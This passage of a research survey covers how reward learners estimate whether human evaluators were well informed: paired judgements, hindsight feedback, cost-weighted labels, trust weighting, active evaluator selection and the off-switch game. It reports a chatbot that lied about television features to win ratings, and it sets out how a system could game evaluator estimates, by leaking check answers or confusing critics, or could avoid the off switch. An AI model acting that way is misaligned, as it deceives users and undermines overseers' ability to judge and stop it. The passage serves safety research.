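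Developers can only make anchors from cases they know how to settle. Theorem 5.2 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows why that matters. It assumes that evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in situations that training didn't cover. Honesty and simulating the evaluator then earn the same reward throughout training, so a training method with no tendency to favour one capable system over another may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem establishes only a risk, which a natural leaning towards correct answers, like the one Burns and colleagues reported, would reduce. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

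### The same clip judged twice

Anchor items test evaluators on questions the developer can already answer. For paired judgements, which don't require a known answer, the evaluator judges an item, receives more information about it, and judges it again.

Suppose evaluators watch 100 clips of the robot hand from the front and approve 80. They then watch the same clips from the side and still approve 30 of those 80. The other 50 approvals, or 62.5 per cent, depended on the evaluators not seeing the side view.

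Showing evaluators a side view helps separate ignorance from indifference because the two predict different second verdicts. Someone who doesn't mind a hand that hovers in front of the ball has no reason to change their mind after seeing the gap. Suppose such people still withdraw 5 per cent of their approvals of hovering hands, while people who mistook hovering for grasping withdraw 90 per cent. One withdrawn approval then multiplies the odds that the evaluator was mistaken by 18. If the evaluator still approves of a hovering hand after the side view, those odds are divided by 9.5, and the learner should start to take seriously the possibility that the approval reflects a preference.

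The figure of 62.5 per cent should be checked against a comparison group, because people also change their minds without new information. If another group watches the front view twice and withdraws 8 of its 80 approvals, the side view accounts for only 42 of the first group's 50 withdrawals, or 52.5 per cent of its original approvals. People may also stick to their first verdict to appear consistent, or take the second viewing as a hint that they were wrong.

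Having different people judge each view would avoid both problems but hide some of the changes. Suppose the side view also turns 5 of the 20 rejections into approvals. The totals would show approvals falling from 80 to 35, a difference of 45, even though 55 verdicts had changed.

Even well-run pairs rely on the normative assumption that the better-informed verdict is closer to what the evaluator wants. This is reasonable when the extra information is a second camera view, but would be less so if it were a persuasive explanation written by the system under evaluation. The second verdict may also be uninformed in some other way, since a third view might overturn more of the 30 remaining approvals. The result also describes only the current policy. After further training, the hand may learn poses that look like a grasp from both sides, so developers would have to collect new pairs.

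### Judging after the outcome

For some kinds of behaviour, evaluators lack information about what happens next. A shopper can't properly judge advice about a television until the television arrives. If they rate the advice straight after the conversation, they are rating their own expectations, which the adviser can inflate.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, where evaluators give their rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be unethical, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would follow. Evaluators see this simulation before they give feedback.

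They tested it on chatbots that helped users choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three options. The chatbot could see a table of every option's features, but the user had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, played both the user and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, so the training involved no human feedback. It made 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. In the baseline, it judged each conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight condition, it first found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

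Liang and colleagues measured the user's true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the user's requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

Reinforcement learning from immediate feedback raised the average rating of a chatbot based on Llama 2 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' true utility fell to −0.71. Users would have done much better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Direct preference optimisation showed a similar pattern, with true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight feedback.

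They then asked 200 people recruited through Prolific to shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy something. Those who bought an item then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
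|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The same people gave both ratings. Before the outcome, participants could hardly distinguish the chatbots. Afterwards, the average rating fell by more than a point for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and barely changed for the one trained on hindsight. The first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other.

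Better information clearly helped here, but the experiment was easier than the general problem in two ways. The researchers told participants what to want, so nobody had to infer whether a low rating came from ignorance or taste. The missing fact was also already in the chatbot's table during the conversation, so showing evaluators the table might have worked as well as simulating the outcome. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody knows the result in advance, but then luck also affects the ratings. If good advice turns out badly 10 per cent of the time, someone who has seen only one outcome may penalise the adviser for bad luck. Outcomes also reveal little about the options a person turned down, so participants who bought nothing got no new information, even if the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable purchase.

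### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulated outcome can be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues respond that the simulator doesn't have to see the chatbot's conversation, so its errors don't depend on what the chatbot claims. A shopper who is told that a television is 8K will expect 8K, but a simulator that uses only the product's features will give the same result whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

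They tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 2 7B, the model the chatbot was based on. In this task, reinforcement learning with the weaker simulator still produced much higher true utility (0.12) than immediate feedback without simulation (−0.71). The larger simulator reached 0.18.

Their argument covers errors that the chatbot might cause, but not errors that it could exploit. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television labelled "ultra HD" as 8K. The chatbot can't change that, but it can steer customers towards those televisions and earn good ratings for purchases that would disappoint real people. This would be a learnable mistake in the sense of Theorem 5.1, with the simulator in the evaluator's place. Comparing a sample of simulated outcomes with real ones would help find such errors.

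A simulation may also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues show that if evaluators see N steps of the future, the difference in value they perceive between two courses of behaviour is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error after 20 steps can still be as large as 1.09, more than the largest reward for a single step. After 50 steps it is at most 0.05. The bound assumes that the evaluator sees those steps accurately, so it says nothing about a faulty simulator.

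### Mixing cheap and costly judgements

Anchors, second views and outcomes all cost more than a glance at a clip, so a developer has to decide how many well-informed judgements to buy. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off in 2024 on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed ending fits a story. They set hypothetical prices of one dollar for an accurate label and ten cents for an unreliable one. They trained Llama 3 8B on the unreliable labels and then on the accurate ones.

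The best mix of cheap and accurate labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because the model would have learned little from the few accurate ones that money could buy. With about $257, the model did best when roughly 90 per cent of the labels were cheap (about 1,200 cheap and 135 accurate), and it reached 77 per cent accuracy. With about $4,100, it was best to buy only accurate labels, and accuracy reached 87 per cent. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted.

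Mallen and Belrose also tried buying accurate labels for the questions the model was least sure about after training on the cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at the $257 budget, a gain within the margin of error, and made no difference at the other budgets.

These proportions may not carry over to human evaluators, because the cheap labels came from a small language model. A person who has seen only one camera angle makes errors that are more consistent than the small model's may have been, and more cheap labels would reinforce them. Buying accurate labels only where the trained model's predictions are uncertain would not correct these errors. If everyone approves the hovering hand, the model will predict with high confidence that hovering is good, and the developer will never pay for a side view. The developer should therefore use at least some of the costly judgements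 on randomly chosen items, including ones that look settled.

To test such methods, researchers need questions that someone can answer correctly. In one established design, called sandwiching, non-experts or people whom the researchers have deliberately handicapped supervise a capable model. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

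Giving evaluators more information helps show what they value, but complete certainty can hide it. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell use the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree about whether to quarantine, and their decisions show how they weigh the two.

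The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who has to approve or reject a clip. Let q be the probability that the clip shows a real grasp, given what the evaluator can see. Let c be the cost of approving a fake and 1 − c the cost of rejecting a real grasp. Approving costs c × (1 − q) on average and rejecting costs (1 − c) × q, so the best rule is to approve whenever

q ≥ c

An evaluator who approves clips with an 81 per cent chance of being real and rejects those with a 79 per cent chance must have a c of about 0.8. For her, approving a fake is four times as bad as rejecting a real grasp. If every clip were obviously real or obviously fake, she would make the same choices with any c between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then determine c from any number of her decisions.

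Their Theorem 4.2 gives a number of decisions that is enough when there is uncertainty. To find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, a learner needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

where p_c measures how common cases close to the evaluator's threshold are. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the learner needs 738.

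The theorem requires the learner to know q for every case and the person to always choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second condition for someone who ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest, such as an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses, it can calculate the probabilities from that evidence alone, and it needs to observe no more decisions than before.

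If the learner doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, it may have to infer that along with c, which comes close to estimating informedness and values together. Theorem 4.10 shows that this is possible under a further condition, roughly that a small change in c can't suddenly make the doctor's decisions much harder to imitate with a rule based on different evidence. For fine estimates, halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

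This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the theorem assumes a great deal about the planner. The doctor may overlook evidence but must use the rest perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell show that a learner can't determine c, even from unlimited data, if it makes only the weaker assumption that a person's decisions are close to the best possible.

The robot-hand evaluators broke this assumption because they misjudged how much they could tell from the video. Suppose that half of the clips that look like a grasp from the front are fakes, but the evaluator thinks that only 5 per cent are. She approves them all, even though she would hate to approve a fake (her c is 0.9). A learner that uses the true figure of 50 per cent will infer that her c is at most 0.5, and so mistake her ignorance for tolerance. The developer could prevent this by checking a sample of clips from the side and telling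 her what proportion were fakes. If she still approved the rest, that would be good evidence that she didn't mind the risk.

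## What the learner does with the estimate

Most methods use the estimate of what an evaluator knew to decide how much each judgement should count in training. A learner can also use it to choose whom to ask next or when to leave a decision to a person.

### Weighting and reversing judgements

The Boltzmann choice model already contains a weighting rule. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B, and let Δ be the reward model's current score for A minus its score for B. Training on this judgement pushes Δ upwards with a force of

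β × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)))

If the model scores the two options equally, the force is β/2. A judgement from an evaluator with a β of 0.2 therefore counts one-fifth as much as one from an evaluator with a β of 1. If β is zero, the judgement has no effect, and if β is negative, a vote for A pushes the model towards B.

The ratio changes once the model scores one option above the other. If it already puts A ahead by 4, another vote for A has a force of 0.018 when β is 1 and 0.062 when β is 0.2, so the less reliable evaluator now has more influence. The model gave the reliable evaluator a 98 per cent chance of choosing A, so that vote adds little. It gave the other evaluator only a 69 per cent chance, so that vote is some evidence that the gap may be larger than 4.

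Hosseini and colleagues argue that this weighting discounts guessers too little early in training, when the learner is still working out who they are. They multiply each judgement's weight by the size of the evaluator's trust value a second time, so an evaluator with one-fifth of another's trust gets about one twenty-fifth of the weight. In their walking task, with two reliable evaluators, two guessers and one reversed evaluator, this raised the score from about 550 to about 950.

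Hosseini and colleagues also compared their method with RIME, which filters out comparisons that look wrong without tracking who made them. When one of four simulated evaluators was reversed, RIME succeeded at the robot sweeping task about half as often as their method. In a running task, their method scored about 800 and RIME at most 570. The advantage narrowed when a guesser replaced the reversed evaluator, and they acknowledge that RIME's designers did not have reversed evaluators in mind.

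Reversal helps most when feedback is scarce. In the walking task, Hosseini and colleagues tested four pairs of groups that differed only in whether one member was a guesser or a reversed evaluator. With 500 comparisons, the group with the reversed evaluator scored higher in three of the four pairs, and its average advantage across all four was 98 points. By 3,000 comparisons, the advantage had disappeared.

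### Discarding judgements

A developer may prefer to drop doubtful judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding evaluators whose consistency falls below a threshold and items on which most evaluators are inconsistent. As a gentler alternative, it suggests keeping these judgements but giving them less weight.

Discarding low-β comparisons can waste a lot of information. When two options are close in value, the information in a comparison is proportional to β², so 25 comparisons with a β of 0.2 provide as much information about the gap as one with a β of 1. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons with a β of 0.2 and 30 with a β of 1. The 1,000 weaker comparisons provide as much information as 40 of the stronger ones, so discarding them would lose more than half of the total. This assumes the errors are independent. If all 1,000 comparisons came from people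 watching through the same misleading camera, the developer would do better to discard them.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps every comparison whose label matches the model's prediction at full weight and adjusts only the others. With 10 to 30 per cent of labels reversed, the resulting policy beat one trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on unaltered labels. Repairing the reversed labels can't fully explain that result. The unaltered labels may also have contained mistakes, or the method may help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

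The same work shows that when each of n pairs is judged once, a learner can recognise reversed labels only where the value gap is larger than roughly log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons and a β of 1. At smaller gaps, honest evaluators sometimes choose the worse option by chance, and the learner can't tell from a single label whether that happened or someone reversed the label.

Leaving out uncertain answers can also hide ignorance. Huang and colleagues exclude tie votes from their agreement score because a tie usually reflects uncertainty or indifference rather than conflict. So if five of nine equally reliable evaluators choose A and the other four call it a tie, the pair can get the same weight as one on which all nine chose A, even though nearly half the group may have been unable to tell which option was better.

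### What no weighting can reveal

Suppose evaluators see only the front camera's view when they compare a real grasp with the hovering robot hand. The clips look the same, so the votes split evenly, and weighting or reversing the votes can't change that.

The learner could at least detect that it has no evidence on this point, but relative weights can hide even that. Hosseini and colleagues divide every trust value by the largest in the group, so the most trusted evaluator always has a trust value of 1 or −1. This keeps training stable, but ten people who are all unable to detect the failure can get the same weights as ten who can. To learn about the failure, the learner needs a judgement from someone with different information.

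### Choosing whom to ask

Active teacher selection, which Freedman and colleagues published in its journal version in 2026, lets the learner decide when to ask for a judgement and from whom. In their model, the learner sees what its actions produce but not how much people value the results. The evaluators share one set of values, and each has a known β and charges a known price. At every step, the learner does the following:

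1. It holds a belief, which gives a probability to each possible combination of item values and action outcomes.
2. It considers every action it could take and every evaluator it could ask. An evaluator would compare two randomly chosen items.
3. It simulates each option, including what it might observe, how its belief would change and what it could earn afterwards.
4. It picks the option with the highest expected total and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from the result. An answer from an evaluator with a β of zero leaves the belief unchanged.

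Asking therefore pays only if the answer could improve later actions by enough to cover the price and the lost turn.

The first test simulated a program that recommends conferences to a PhD student. In one version, papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. The program can recommend one of three conferences, each with a different mix of papers, or ask one of three professors, whose βs are 0, 0.01 and 50.

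Freedman and colleagues compared active selection with two learners that acted at random, one of which never asked questions. A second group of baselines mixed questions and recommendations at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then stopped asking and recommended whichever conference looked best. The second group resembles ordinary training, which collects a batch of feedback before using it.

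Active selection earned the most reward over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It recommended the best conference about twice as often as the learner that never asked questions. The fixed-schedule learners also found the best conference but used more of the early steps to ask questions. When active selection could choose when to ask a question but not whom to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference.

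The comparison probably overstates the benefit of active selection. The fixed-schedule learners could consult only the professor with a β of 0.01, who would prefer a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 just 52 per cent of the time. Active selection could ask the professor with a β of 50, who is almost never wrong. The results show that knowing whom to trust helps, but the learner received that knowledge in advance.

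The second experiment was the simulated vaccine trial, in which the evaluators are three kinds of COVID-19 test. At each step, the learner can give a patient one of two vaccines or no vaccine, or use the step to run a test. Active selection found the best vaccine without excessive testing. A baseline that assigned the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average, though it never learned which vaccine was best.

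Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random baseline did well because it lost no reward to testing. A test lost reward mainly by using up a step in which a randomly chosen vaccine would have earned about 6.1 on average. The largest direct penalty for a test was 0.31. The best vaccine earns 7.5, about 1.4 more than a random choice, so the learner needs four or five later steps to make up for one test.

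Both tests were small enough for the learner to track its beliefs in a table of possible values. A language model's reward function could take far too many forms for a table, and Freedman and colleagues leave the necessary approximations to future work.

### When a noisier evaluator teaches more

A less reliable evaluator is sometimes the better one to ask. In the conference example, the learner needs to know how much better application papers are than benchmark papers. If application papers are better by 3, the conference with mostly application papers is worth 6.6 and the next best is worth 5.6. If they are better by only 1, the first conference is worth 5.0 and the second 5.2. The table shows how often different evaluators would choose the application paper in each case.

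| Evaluator | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 95% |
| β = 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| guesses 30% of the time, otherwise always right | 85% | 85% |

The evaluator with a β of 50 quickly shows which paper is better but gives the same answer whether the gap is 1 or 3. The evaluator with a β of 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so 20 answers would usually distinguish the two cases. Too much noise makes them hard to distinguish again. With a β of 0.01, it would take about 40,000 answers for the difference in error rates to reach twice its standard error.

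Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, worked out when each kind of evaluator helps. If the learner doesn't know which option is better, it should ask the most reliable person. Once it knows which is better and needs to learn by how much, a less reliable evaluator, with a β of about 1, can be more informative. Their method chooses the evaluator whose next answer should reduce the learner's expected error the most.

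They tested it on restaurant recommendations. The learner estimated how much people care about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness by asking 21 simulated evaluators with βs between 0 and 4. Over 100 questions, averaged across 100 runs, their method had lower error than always asking the most reliable evaluator, choosing evaluators at random or always using a β of 1. The most informative β fell as the learner became more certain. The learner knew every β, and all evaluators charged the same.

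This advantage depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. The last row of the table describes someone who lacks the relevant facts on 30 per cent of questions, so their answers carry no information about the size of the gap. A learner that treated this person as having a low β would choose to query them for information they can't provide.

Active selection cannot correct a blind spot that every available evaluator shares, unless the developer adds options such as a side view of the robot hand.

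### Leaving the decision to a person

A system that is unsure what people want can also wait for someone to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) examines when it should wait. In the game, the system can take an action, switch itself off or wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the system off. The human and the system want the same outcome, but each may see only part of the situation.

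Suppose the system's observations provide no information about the situation beyond what the human has already observed. Garber and colleagues prove that there is then a best joint plan in which the system always waits. The human has all the information behind any decision the system would make, so the human can choose at least as well, and waiting has no penalty in this model. This extends an earlier result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumed a fully informed human.

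The guarantee fails when the system has relevant information that the human lacks. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a system has written code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the system has information about which version the code suits. Code for the old version is worth running on average because it does little harm on the new version, whereas code for the new version crashes the old one.

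If the system always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which kind of code it wrote. She allows the code only on the new version, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the system runs old-style code at once and waits only with new code. The human is perfectly rational in both cases, but her decision can't use facts that only the system has.

If the system can tell the human everything it has observed before she decides, there is again guaranteed to be a best plan in which it always waits. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving her only some extra information can make the system wait less often under the best plan.

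These results assume that the human reasons perfectly and makes a single decision, and that the shared payoff captures what she wants. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not, in which case a plan that avoids the off switch to maximise the payoff could be harmful.

If a system estimates how well-informed a person is, a low estimate gives it a reason to go ahead without asking them. If that estimate is wrong, the system will ignore someone who had good grounds to stop it. It would be safer for the system to treat a low estimate as a reason to tell the person more, and to let them switch it off in the meantime.

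### Gaming the estimate

Once the estimate of how well-informed an evaluator is affects rewards, training can change the learner's behaviour in ways that distort the estimate. The risks below follow from how reinforcement learning works and are not experimental findings.

In the earlier two-state model, an evaluator was equally likely to be informed or uninformed, and a grasp they approved had a 67 per cent chance of being successful. If the evaluator had answered three check questions correctly, that chance rose to 85 per cent. Suppose the system also writes a report on each attempt, and the report happens to contain the answers to the check questions. Uninformed evaluators then answer as well as informed ones, so correct answers are no longer evidence that an evaluator is informed, and the true chance is still 67 per cent. The learner uses 85 per cent anyway, and training reinforces reports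 that contain the answers.

The system could also gain by confusing people who object. In the same model, when an evaluator rejects the work, the chance that the system succeeded is 13 per cent if the evaluator answered one check question correctly and 35 per cent if they got it wrong. A confusing report that makes critics fail the question would therefore raise the credit the system gets for bad work.

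Rewarding a system for informing people creates a different problem. Suppose a system earns a bonus equal to the estimated probability that the evaluator was informed. An explanation raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.9, but the time the evaluator spends reading it counts as a loss of 0.2. The system gains 0.1 by giving the explanation, even if the evaluator would have reached the same verdict without it. This resembles overjustification, except that the bonus causes it rather than the evaluator's suspicion. An explanation is worth reading only if it might change the verdict or a later decision, so a developer should not reward informedness for its own sake.

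A partial defence is to estimate how informed the evaluator is from facts the system can't influence, such as which cameras the evaluator had and how much time the task allowed. Liang and colleagues used a similar idea to argue that a simulator needn't see the chatbot's conversation. Developers could also give some evaluators the full facts on randomly chosen items and check whether these evaluators' verdicts match the learner's corrected verdicts. If the verdicts agree less as training continues, the system has probably found a way to exploit the estimate.

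### People wrongly classed as ignorant

A learner can also exclude well-informed evaluators. Suppose a developer drops anyone who gets five or more of their first ten test questions wrong. Among 1,000 evaluators who are right 80 per cent of the time, about 33 will be dropped by chance. If an unfamiliar interface lowers another group's accuracy to 70 per cent, about 150 in every 1,000 will be dropped. Both groups are useful and the difference in accuracy is small, but the second group loses people at more than four times the rate.

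Active selection of evaluators can make errors in the learner's estimates permanent, because a learner that stops asking someone also stops collecting the answers that could correct its estimate of them. Sending a fixed share of questions to randomly chosen evaluators would let the learner keep revising its estimate of every evaluator. Freedman and colleagues warn that experts may charge more if they belong to privileged groups, so costs could also reproduce existing inequities.

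Weighting by agreement carries a similar risk. Huang and colleagues say their method reduces the influence of "ambiguous or controversial comparisons", but a comparison may be controversial because people want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends separating genuine disagreement from unreliable answers, and making the policy cautious where the reward is uncertain. Caution would at least stop the policy from pursuing high scores based on doubtful judgements.

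Few of these safeguards have experimental support. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model with equal scores, but they tested this only on simulated evaluators, and it failed when reversed evaluators outnumbered reliable ones. They suggest using outside anchors to settle the sign, but leave that to future work. Freedman and colleagues propose demographic audits and fairness constraints but tested neither. An audit would need anchor items or better-informed second judgements, because a difference in estimated reliability between two groups could mean either that the estimate is biased or that one group had less information.
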